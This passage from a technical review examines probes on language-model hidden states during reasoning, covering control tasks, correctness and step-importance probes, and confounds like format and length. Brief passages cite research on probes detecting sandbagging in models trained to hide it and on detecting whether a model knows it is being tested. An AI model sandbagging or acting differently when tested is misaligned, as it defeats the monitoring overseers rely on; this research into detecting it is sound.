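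It takes less computation to choose the layer on the training data and test on separate datasets, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Sometimes the choice of layer hardly matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared three late layers of each model, and the averages ran from 0.819 to 0.838 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 0.794 to 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested with ordinary cross-validation for probes of correctness. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for the other, and both differences were well within the variation between folds. However, the ordinary version fixed the number of dimensions in advance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the score is inflated when the best option is picked on the test data.

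### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels and running everything again checks the whole procedure, since accuracy should then fall to chance. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to recognise which of five kinds of contribution a conversation needed, where guessing scores 0.20. With shuffled labels the probe still reached about 0.29, which they treat as the floor. With the real labels it scored 0.506 before the model reasoned and 0.335 at the end, only 0.045 above the floor. When accuracy stays up after shuffling, *Model validation in machine learning* advises checking both the procedure and the shuffling.

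Shuffling destroys every pattern in the labels, including the ones a probe might exploit for the wrong reason. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more specific test. In their control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it everywhere, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

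When predicting parts of speech, linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks with similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity in this form.

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted it to reasoning traces. They labeled each state by whether copying it into another run produces the right answer, which happens more often for states early in a trace. A probe might therefore detect a state's position and predict the success rate at that position. In one control, they gave all states at the same position the same random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The table shows the mean AUROC over 25 tasks.

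| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position alone accounts for little of the result, but the controls test only that explanation. A probe that relied on the kind of word at a given position would pass both controls.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity because the ideal solver of a word-based control is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned little itself. Random tags depend on the identity of the word, which the hidden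 state contains, so a high control score can reflect what is in the hidden states as well as the power of the probe.

### Do simple probes avoid learning the task?

Mehrafarin and Konstas, like many others, defend linear probes as simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task themselves. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction between reading and learning. They argue that the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate of mutual information, however complex the probe is. But by their own argument, that quantity is already known, because it equals the information in the text. They end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction, which requires limiting the probe's complexity.

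Linearity limits a probe less than the defence requires. A linear probe can fit any labelling of 750 points in 5,120 dimensions. It also learned the arbitrary labels that Mehrafarin and Konstas attached to positions well enough to reach 0.615 on new questions. But it can't represent interactions between columns, such as the one in the matching-signs example. In the step "16 − 3 = 13", a probe that identifies subtraction may be detecting little more than the minus sign, whereas the correctness of the result depends on all three numbers jointly. If a linear probe can tell correct equations from incorrect ones, with numbers it was not trained on, and a word-count baseline can't, then some layer has probably combined the numbers. Testing whether the model goes on to use the result takes interventions on the hidden states.

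Besides simplicity, one reason to prefer linear probes is that parts of a language model also read hidden states linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that because attention and the output layer use linear maps, any feature they read must lie along fixed directions. Feed-forward layers, however, can combine columns and may read information that no linear probe finds. Saurez and colleagues trained a small model on division in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around at 97) and replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. In some runs, that network gave the right answer about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states managed about 20%. The model was therefore using information in its hidden states that the linear probe mostly missed.

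## What probes have recovered from reasoning steps

Researchers have trained probes to predict four properties of a reasoning step: its position in the trace, the operation it performs, whether the trace will reach the right answer, and whether the trace needs the step. A reader can find the first two in the text by the time the step ends, so the main question is how much information the hidden states add to the text. The last two depend partly on what the model writes later, so a probe for them makes a forecast, and it may succeed by detecting something that precedes the outcome, such as the difficulty of the problem.

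### The number of the step

Sun and colleagues studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained only to continue text; the instruct model, trained further to follow instructions; and the distilled model, trained further on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Each version answered GSM8K questions in steps marked "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the hidden state just before each marker served as the step vector. For every step number and layer, Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate that step's vectors from all the others, using 80% of the vectors for training and 20% for testing. They apparently didn't keep the steps of a problem together in the split, but this matters little for this label, because each problem has only one step of each number and recognising the problem doesn't reveal which step a vector comes from.

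The probe for step 1 exceeded 0.99 accuracy at every layer of all three models, and the probe for step 2 did so from layer 2 onward. Probes for later steps reached high accuracy in deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy at layer 0 ranged from 0.58 in the base model to 0.77 in the distilled one, and it passed 0.90 only after layer 6.

The vector for step 1 comes from the end of the prompt, which always reads "Solution:", so the probe only has to recognise that ending. For the other step numbers, a program could get every label right from the text by finding the latest marker and adding one. The finding is therefore that, within a few layers, the model holds the number in a form that a weighted sum can recover, just before it has to write the next marker.

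Probes also worked on versions of the model they were not trained on, with accuracy from 0.87 to 1.00 for steps 2 to 5 at the best layer. The three versions share the same original weights, so further training evidently left the directions the probes use mostly in place. Probes might not transfer as well between unrelated models.

Sun and colleagues take this transfer to mean that the hidden states track progress in the reasoning rather than absolute position. But the label is an absolute count of steps, and solutions average 4.5 steps for the instruct model, 6.6 for the base model and 6.9 for the distilled one. The third step comes two thirds of the way through an average solution from the instruct model, and less than halfway through one from the distilled model. A probe that finds third steps in both is more likely to be detecting how many steps have gone by than what share of the work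 is done.

Without retraining, the probes trained on GSM8K also reached best-layer accuracies of at least 0.85 on MATH-500 and 0.89 on MMLU, which covers many subjects. Both tests kept the "Step" markers. In a harder test without the format instructions, Sun and colleagues report accuracies of 0.93, 0.84, 0.83, 0.84 and 0.88 for steps 1 to 5. They conclude that the probes capture reasoning progress rather than formatting.

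These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least 82% of the time. An answer of 4.6 steps yields about 5.6 vectors, counting the one before the final answer, and at most one of them has any given step number. Sun and colleagues weighted the two classes equally in training, which discourages always answering "no", but accuracy alone doesn't show how well a probe finds the rare class. Suppose 9% of the vectors are fifth steps, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.90, yet fewer than half of the vectors it flags are fifth steps.

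This calculation assumes that the test vectors kept their natural class proportions, and the shuffled-label control suggests that they did. A probe trained on random labels should average 0.50 on a test set with equal classes, but the control averaged 0.59. An AUROC for each step number would remove the ambiguity. A baseline that uses only the number of tokens so far would also help, since later steps come later in the text whatever the format.

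### The operation in the step

Jeong and colleagues probed for eight operation labels that GPT-5 gave to chunks of reasoning. These labels are harder to infer from the text than a step number, and here the researchers did compare their probes with the text. They used traces with correct answers from three models, on mathematics problems and questions that call for a theorem. They sampled up to 300 chunks per operation for training and 60 for testing. The training and test sets share few questions (14 of 608 for Qwen3-8B).

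Jeong and colleagues' probe reduces a chunk's hidden state to 128 principal components and then applies linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the class averages relative to the spread within each class. A chunk's score for an operation is its position along the line from the average of all other chunks to the average for that operation. The two baselines are logistic regressions, one using only the chunk's position in the trace and the other only its word counts. The main results use the state of each chunk's middle token, but the comparison with the baselines uses the average state over the chunk. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight operations.

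| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Word counts alone score nearly as high as the hidden states, which add between 0.04 and 0.10. The gain is clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a probe for producing few false positives when true cases are rare. Chance on this measure is about 0.125 for eight equally sized classes. The probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states reached 0.742, compared with 0.549 for word counts. Word counts did slightly better on this measure only for decomposition, the splitting of a problem into parts, because models use stock phrases when they do it.

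The word baseline, however, reads only one chunk at a time, whereas a hidden state also carries information from the question and everything written before the chunk. Jeong and colleagues did not combine words with position or give the baseline the preceding chunk, so part of the gain may come from context that a better text classifier could use.

They also tested the probe's reliance on vocabulary with chunks that contained words typical of a different operation. The probe still averaged 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then compared each chunk with one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. In the median case, the probe's scores put the chunk closer to the one with the same operation for all eight operations, but the confidence interval included zero for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. Arithmetic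 was also the weakest operation among chunks made up mostly of digits and mathematical symbols, with an AUROC of 0.816 on a test with ten arithmetic chunks. The probe therefore adds least for the operations that are easiest to identify from their notation.

Position in the trace matters less. When Jeong and colleagues tested the Qwen3-8B probe separately on each fifth of the trace, mean AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973. Without retraining, the same probe reached 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.948 on MATH-500.

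The same method was also run on *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, with labels such as question, response and speculation, to test whether it would find structure in any set of labels. The mean AUROC over layers was 0.551, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations with equally small samples. The method therefore doesn't score highly on every set of labels, but the low score may also arise because the literary labels are vaguer or GPT-5 applies them less consistently.

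The probe also works on steps that contain mistakes. Jeong and colleagues took Qwen3-8B traces with wrong final answers and compared chunks containing a factual error with sound chunks of the same operation. The mean AUROC was 0.955 for the faulty chunks and 0.971 for the sound ones. A high score for an operation is therefore no evidence that the model carried it out correctly.

### Whether the answer will be right

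The most striking probe scores are for correctness. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine models solve MATH-500 problems in numbered steps and labelled each trace by whether its final answer was wrong. They used the hidden state at the last token of the whole trace as the step vector. They trained a logistic regression on 100 problems, chose the layer by cross-validation on the same problems, and tested the probe on 200 others. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.953.

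The alternatives did much worse on these 200 problems. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 gave 0.674, because its ratings were nearly always high, averaging 4.87 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. Sampling five answers and checking their agreement gave 0.823 but took five times as much computation to generate. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in them.

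The score of 0.953 is the best of the five that they report on new problems:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The probe for the 3B model scores 0.953 in the comparison with other methods and 0.956 in the survey of models. The cross-validated scores are noisy and somewhat inflated because they come from 100 problems and the best of several layers. The smallest model's probe scored almost 0.2 lower on new problems. The other four models, including the largest, Qwen2.5-72B (0.977), have only cross-validated scores.

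Some of the traces labelled wrong may be unfinished. Qwen2.5-72B solved 33% of the problems, about half as many as the 7B model, although larger models in a family usually do better. Yuan and colleagues limited generation to 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the experiment, which cuts off any trace that reaches the limit before it gives an answer. If many traces were cut off, a probe at the last token would only need to tell an interrupted sentence from a completed answer. That would also explain why ten training problems were enough for a cross-validated AUROC of 0.917. Yuan and colleagues do not report how many traces reached the limit, so this explanation is a conjecture.

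Yuan and colleagues' most surprising claim is that the hidden state of the first step alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.787. A classifier using the words of that step reached 0.590, and they call the gap of 0.20 concealment. The first-step score comes from 89 traces, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. The full-trace probe scored 0.800 on those traces, so their claim that the first step achieves 98% of full performance is relative to 0.800, not 0.953. They report 200 traces for the comparison with the word classifier, so the two classifiers may not have been scored on the same traces.

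Question difficulty could also explain the gap. The hidden state at the end of step 1 reflects the question, while the word classifier received only the step. A probe that recognises hard questions would predict failure from the first step without detecting any error.

Yuan and colleagues checked whether the probe was detecting only how difficult a problem was. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces of the same problem. Each model had between 13 and 24 problems with both kinds of trace. For Qwen2.5-3B, the mean error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for right ones. The difference was between 0.55 and 0.69 standard deviations for three models, but only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B. For the distilled DeepSeek model, which had 14 such problems, wrong traces scored slightly lower than right ones. The probe therefore detects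 more than difficulty in at least some models. But the check used complete traces, so it doesn't cover the prediction from step 1.

The direction learned from mathematics did not carry over to other subjects. On ARC-Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning, the probes trained on MATH-500 scored 0.54 and 0.55 for the 3B and 7B models. For the 3B model, a probe trained on ARC itself did no better on new questions.

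Sun and colleagues also predicted whether solutions were correct, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, and compared their probe with two simpler signals. The probe used the hidden state before the final answer and the change since the last step. Its AUROC was 0.852 at the best layer, averaged over three random seeds. The number of steps alone gave 0.649, and the model's next-word probabilities, read at intermediate layers by applying the output layer early (the logit lens), gave 0.765. After they balanced the lengths of right and wrong solutions, the probe still scored 0.847. They did not test a classifier on the words.

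Sun and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that the path between steps carries information about correctness beyond the final position. They base the claim on features of the change between steps, which did best, but that ranking came from a single random seed. In their averages over three seeds, the state before the answer reached 0.859 by itself and 0.853 with the change added, and both figures vary by more than 0.02 between seeds.

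Early steps were much less informative here than in the MATH-500 experiments. Probes on features from the first two or three steps had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.63, averaged over layers. The two results don't conflict, since the models and data differ. The gap may arise because GSM8K questions vary less in difficulty, which would leave an early probe less to detect.

Unlike the probes for step numbers, the correctness probe depended heavily on its training data. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on GSM8K answers written without the prescribed format. Those last answers came from the same model and the same kind of question as the training data, so much of what the probe had learned must be specific to the layout.

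### Comparing a correctness probe with the whole text

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, add the missing text baseline and use a much larger sample. They collected 144,000 traces from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They split each trace at blank lines into steps of at least 400 tokens and took the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at one token per step. Their probe is a small transformer with 15 to 17 million parameters that takes these states in order as input, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss.

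The probe predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A baseline that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verifies or backtracks and where the answer appears, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to credit a probe with using the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by 0.05, which this probe did not. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, so the hidden states contributed some predictive information.

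Whether the probe passes the 0.05 test depends on how well the baseline uses the text. The baseline combines its eleven features with decision trees. A logistic regression on the same features scored lower, at 0.755 and 0.738 for the two models. Against that baseline, the probe would have passed the test for both models.

Subhnil and colleagues also tested for leakage. They first kept all traces of a problem on one side of the split, then repeated the experiment with a split by trace, in which 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with the training set. The AUROC rose by less than 0.01, so memorising individual problems evidently helps a probe little when there are tens of thousands of them. The risk is greater in a set of 100 problems.

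### Finding the step where a trace fails

A probe that predicts a wrong answer may still be unable to show where the reasoning went wrong. To find out, Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue from points within each wrong trace, usually 8 or 16 times per point. They counted a point as recoverable if more than 10% of the continuations from it, or from some later point in the trace, ended correctly. Some traces were unrecoverable from the start. Others stayed recoverable to the end, so another attempt might have worked. The rest became unrecoverable at a particular step, which the researchers call the pit step.

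The correctness probe missed most wrong traces of the kinds that another attempt from the end would not repair. At a cut-off of 0.5, it classified as correct 81% of the 8B model's wrong traces with a pit step and 80% of those on problems out of reach, but only 47% of those that stayed recoverable. For the 4B model, the rates were 71%, 72% and 49%. The probe could miss most of these failures and still be well calibrated overall because right answers were more common than wrong ones.

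A second probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, ranked the failures differently. For the 8B model, the original probe scored a random trace with a pit step above a random recoverable one 76% of the time, and the second probe did so 40% of the time. Both used the same hidden states, so one set of states can support opposite rankings. The probes also differed in how they were built and trained, so the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

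Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the pit step in completed traces from the 4B model. The simplest baseline was a rule that uses only the trace's length and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. Pit steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. The probe came within two steps of the pit step 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and the rule did better in all ten training runs. Averaging five of these probes gave a result 2.6 percentage points better than the rule under one of two training settings and no clear improvement under the other. For the 8B model, they tried only a probe trained on success rates, which scored about 43% at best, compared with 50% for the rule.

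The hidden states may still contain the information despite these results. The labels are noisy, because a handful of continuations gives only a rough estimate of the chance of recovery. Labels from two separate rounds of continuations differed on the kind of failure for 84 of 815 shared traces. In about half of all traces, the state used for the last step came from an earlier step.

Whether a step is a pit step also depends on what the model would go on to write, which the text up to that step may not determine. This limits any probe applied during generation. The probe for pit steps had the whole trace available and still did no better than a guess based on length.

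### Whether the trace needs the step

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if the model cannot reach the right answer without it, so a correct step can still be unimportant. They studied five reasoning models on MATH-500 and HARP, a larger collection of mathematics problems, and treated each sentence as a step. They kept only problems that a model solved with its reasoning and rarely solved without it.

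To label the steps, Nikankin and colleagues first removed sentences that give the answer and cut the trace at the point where the model could already answer. They then used the gradients of the later text's probabilities to estimate how strongly each step influenced later ones. Steps with little direct or indirect influence on the answer counted as removable. They tried deleting the others one at a time, keeping a deletion if at least four of five sampled answers were still right and the model still gave the shortened text a fairly high probability. The remaining steps counted as important and made up 20% to 25% of the shortened traces on HARP. They left out steps in neither group, so their probes only had to distinguish removable steps from important ones.

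Their main probe averages a step's hidden states over its tokens, concatenates the averages from all layers and passes them to a neural network with one hidden layer. On balanced test sets from HARP, its accuracy was 80.0% to 82.5%, depending on the model. A linear probe on the same input reached 75.0% to 80.4%, and a linear probe on the average over layers reached 73.0% to 77.8%. On MATH-500, the linear probe with all layers did about as well as the neural network. A linear probe can therefore recover most of the signal.

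All these figures are somewhat optimistic. Nikankin and colleagues trained each probe for 30 rounds and report the best test accuracy from any round. They also don't mention keeping all the steps from a problem in either the training set or the test set. Having steps from the same problem in both sets would help a probe less here than with a correctness label, because every trace contains both important and removable steps.

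The labels come from gradients and the probes use hidden states, so the result could be circular. To rule this out, the researchers made new labels by trying deletions in random order, without gradients. With these labels, probe accuracy on HARP was 79.6% to 82.6%, about the same as before. It fell to 50% with fully random labels.

A step's label depends on the sentences that follow it, but its hidden state contains nothing about them. Nikankin and colleagues infer that models represent a step's importance before they write the rest of the solution. Part of the probe's accuracy probably comes from recognizing the type of sentence, since "Let's analyze" is easier to do without than a line that derives an equation. A regression on surface features such as length, position, number of digits and stock phrases did better than chance but clearly worse than the probe. When the researchers gave the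 model the step without the text before it, accuracy on HARP dropped to between 57% and 73%, so the preceding text matters a great deal.

They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong language model, to classify 1,500 steps from each model and dataset. It was right at most about 60% of the time, even with the full trace, and they conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to classify the steps. But besides having access to hidden states, the probe learned from thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini had none. Gemini's instructions also defined a removable step as one whose removal leaves the later steps logically supported, whereas the labels record whether a particular model can still produce the answer. The two criteria can disagree because a model may be able to fill a logical gap by itself.

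Another of their experiments suggests that the text does contain the signal. They gave one model's traces to a different model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states to predict the first model's labels. The probe was as accurate as one trained on the first model's own states. The second model saw only the question and the written steps, so a capable reader must be able to recover from them whatever the probe detected. The same accuracy would follow if both models had learned to recognise the kind of sentence that later reasoning builds on, without the first model keeping a private record of which steps matter.

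## Dataset, format and length as rival explanations

Researchers often take examples of each kind of reasoning from a different benchmark, but benchmarks also differ in topic, layout and length. A probe trained on such data can score perfectly just by recognising the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues, whose 750 questions were the earlier example of perfect separability, set out to demonstrate this problem, but their method for removing the confound has a flaw.

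### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues probed Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, for deduction (drawing a conclusion that must hold if the premises do), induction (generalising from observed cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some evidence). They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks and labelled every question by its benchmark, whatever reasoning it requires. Questions from LogiQA 2.0, which asks logic questions about a short passage, were labelled deduction; those from ARC-Challenge, which asks science questions, induction; and those from αNLI, which gives two observations and two hypotheses that might explain them, abduction.

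Each vector in this study is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it is not a step vector. The researchers also switched off thinking mode, in which Qwen3 writes a separate block of reasoning before its answer. All the prompts end with the same words, so the last token itself contains no information about the question, and the probe scored near chance in the early layers. Accuracy rose with depth and reached 100% at layer 32 in five-fold cross-validation.

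The three classes looked just as distinct in the geometry at layer 32. For questions the model answered correctly, Sahoo and colleagues estimated each class's intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The estimates were 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. The centres of any two classes were further apart than the average class radius, and less than 1.5% of the points fell inside another class's region.

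Four further results led them to attribute all of this to format:

- A probe for the source benchmark also reached 100%.
- They used ridge regression, a penalised form of linear regression, to predict the hidden states from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the predictions, a procedure called residualisation. New probes on the remainders scored about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%.
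- They compared each written answer with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, using the model's last-layer states as vectors for both. The closest description matched the benchmark's label for 42.5% of the answers.
- They steered the model on questions it had got wrong, by adding a vector that points from one class mean to another. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% on average for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

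Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the format of the task and that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

### Why the accuracy had to fall

The fall to 33.5% looks like the decisive result, but the design guarantees it. Let y be the reasoning type of a question, s its benchmark, and m_y the mean hidden state of type y. Then

h = m_y + e, where e averages to zero within each type

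best prediction of h from s = m_y, because s and y always coincide

residual = h − m_y = e, which averages to zero for every type

This holds regardless of why the means differ. If the model computed the reasoning type and stored it in a separate column, the regression would erase that column as completely as one that responds to LogiQA's layout.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a concept from hidden states, proves that when all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. When all class means are zero, every class's average score is the probe's constant b, so the probe does no better than one that gives b to every row. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so nonzero weights can't lower its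 training loss. Ridge regression leaves a small part of the class means behind, but this doesn't fix the test.

In a later post, EleutherAI proved that replacing the states with their residuals after regression on the labels is the smallest change that removes all linear information about those labels. Benchmark and reasoning type coincide here, so Sahoo and colleagues in effect removed all linear information about the property they were looking for. EleutherAI also warns that the procedure can make the labels easier for a nonlinear classifier to find. Suppose a column contains only 0s and 1s, with a mean of 0.3 in one class and 0.6 in the other. The residuals are −0.3 and 0.7 in the first class and −0.6 and 0.4 in the second, so each value now identifies the class. A nonlinear probe's success on the residuals would therefore not be evidence about reasoning either.

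The theorem concerns the loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. For example, suppose a column has nine entries of −1 and one of 9 in the first class, and nine entries of 1 and one of −9 in the second. Both means are zero, yet the column orders 81% of the cross-class pairs correctly. A logistic regression would still give the column zero weight, because the rare large errors would add too much to the loss.

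Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is conservative and may remove real signal. They suggest regressing out only option count and response length, but leave that for future work. This milder test would probably not settle the matter, since their probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when every question had four options. Differences in vocabulary and topic would remain, so a high score would be as ambiguous as before.

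Their result for option count also looks wrong. They report that a classifier using only the number of options reaches 33.3%, which is what a classifier gets by giving every question the same label. But every two-option question comes from αNLI, so a classifier could get all 250 of those right. Choosing one label for all the four-option questions would get another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750, or 66.7%.

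The regression provides little information about the three dimensions. Subtracting a class's mean moves all its points together and leaves the distances between them unchanged, so this step alone would leave the TwoNN estimates at 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6. Only the adjustment for response length could change them. Format may well explain why the dimensions differ, but the study doesn't test this. The classes also differ in size, because the model correctly answered 183 LogiQA, 234 ARC and 228 αNLI questions.

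The evidence from the written answers is also weak. With 750 answers, the standard error under chance is about 1.7 percentage points, so 42.5% is clearly above the expected 33.3%. The excess may be small because the model's reasoning hardly varies, or because similarity to a short description is a poor way to recognise a kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues did not test the method on texts whose reasoning type was known.

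The steering test used at most 15 questions. With 15, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question, and even a vector that beat all 20 random directions would have reached only p = 1/21, or 0.048. The test also counts corrected answers, but steering could change the type of reasoning without correcting any. Each steering vector runs from one benchmark's mean to another's, so even a clear effect could have come from other differences between the benchmarks.

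Sahoo and colleagues have a better, though indirect, argument that their probe detected which benchmark a question came from rather than the type of reasoning it required. They note that the benchmarks match the reasoning types only roughly, since ARC questions may call for several kinds of reasoning. The output of a probe that detected the reasoning type should therefore differ from the benchmark's label on some questions, but theirs never did. This is plausible evidence, although nobody labelled the individual questions to find out how rough the match is.

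In this design, reasoning type and source correspond one to one, so the probe for type and the probe for source had to score the same. No analysis of these hidden states alone can show which of the two the probes detect. Such data can neither support nor refute the claim that a model represents the three types separately.

### What can stand in for a step's label

Taking all steps from one benchmark removes the difference in source, but not the other confounds. In the solution to Janet's problem, both subtractions come before the multiplication. If most solutions in a dataset had this order, a probe for the operation could succeed by detecting the step number. In longer traces, a step's position is also related to its function. *AbductionBench* (2026) examined traces from eight models on abductive problems and found that mentions of the evidence cluster in the first fifth, backtracking and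 uncertainty peak near the middle, and the correct hypothesis appears mostly in the last fifth.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that, on three sets of mathematics problems, wrong answers from Qwen3-8B tended to have longer traces than right ones, and that harder problems also produced longer traces. The state at the end of a trace may reflect how much text came before it, so a probe could predict failure from length alone.

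Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how strong a shortcut prompt length can be. The task was to use the state at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-0.6B to distinguish questions that require reasoning from questions that require recalling a fact. When the reasoning questions came from MATH-500 and the factual ones from PopQA, a collection of trivia questions, prompt length alone gave an accuracy of about 0.965.

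Probes can also rely on stock phrases. A probe for backtracking, for example, may detect little more than the word "wait". *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that probes for three kinds of misbehaviour did worse after the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour. In models trained to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 on unfiltered text.

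The topic of the problem can also predict the label. If a model fails more often on geometry than on algebra, a probe can predict failure by detecting that a problem is about geometry. A grouped split doesn't prevent this, because the training and test sets can both contain geometry problems.

### When regression can help

Regression is a reasonable way to remove these confounds only if they overlap weakly with the label. Suppose the label y and the confound z both take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and a column of the hidden state depends on both:

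column = a × y + c × z + noise

If ρ is the correlation between y and z, regressing the column on z leaves

a × (y − ρz) + noise

The regression reduces the label-dependent gap between the two classes in the column from 2a to 2a(1 − ρ²). If y and z agree on 75% of the steps, ρ is 0.5 and three quarters of the gap remains. If they agree on 95%, ρ is 0.9 and only 19% remains. In the design that Sahoo and colleagues used, y and z overlap completely, so the regression removes the whole gap.

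*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same collapse for methods that force a model's predictions to be uncorrelated with a confound, and adds that what these methods discard isn't always a nuisance. When researchers predict alcohol misuse from brain scans, age is a confound, but ageing may also change the brain in ways that affect the risk of misuse. Removing everything that age predicts would discard that effect too. Likewise, a model may do its arithmetic late in a trace because it has to set up the equations first. An arithmetic signal that rises towards the end then partly reflects position and partly tracks the arithmetic correctly.

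### Designs that separate the label from its rivals

It is safer to break the overlap when collecting the data, for example by varying the label within a single dataset. Sahoo and colleagues propose comparing question subtypes within LogiQA. *AbductionBench* compares correct with incorrect traces within each dataset before averaging the differences, so a dataset that is both harder and wordier than the others can't produce the result by itself. For reasoning types, *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) offers suitable material. It poses both deduction and abduction as syllogisms (short arguments with two premises) to compare how well models handle them. A probe on these items could not rely on the difference between a science question and a logic passage, but it could still detect differences in the instructions.

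Another option is to make every label occur in every format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or is talking to an ordinary user. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. The benchmark prompts were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova first selected user prompts with a matching distribution of lengths. She then added two groups to break the link between label and format: ordinary prompts that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often probes on layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified each group as a test.

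| Training data | Benchmark questions (test) | MuTual dialogue (test) | User prompts (ordinary use) | User prompts in benchmark format (ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast followed the format in both new groups. Rewriting the user prompts in a formal, academic style without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone. Devbunova interprets the second row as evidence that a probe can learn the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label. But all the ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts do, so the second probe may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content. The formats in its test set also appeared in its training set.

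When each combination is equally common, crossing also has the advantage that the correlation ρ is zero, so regressing out the format no longer weakens the signal for the label.

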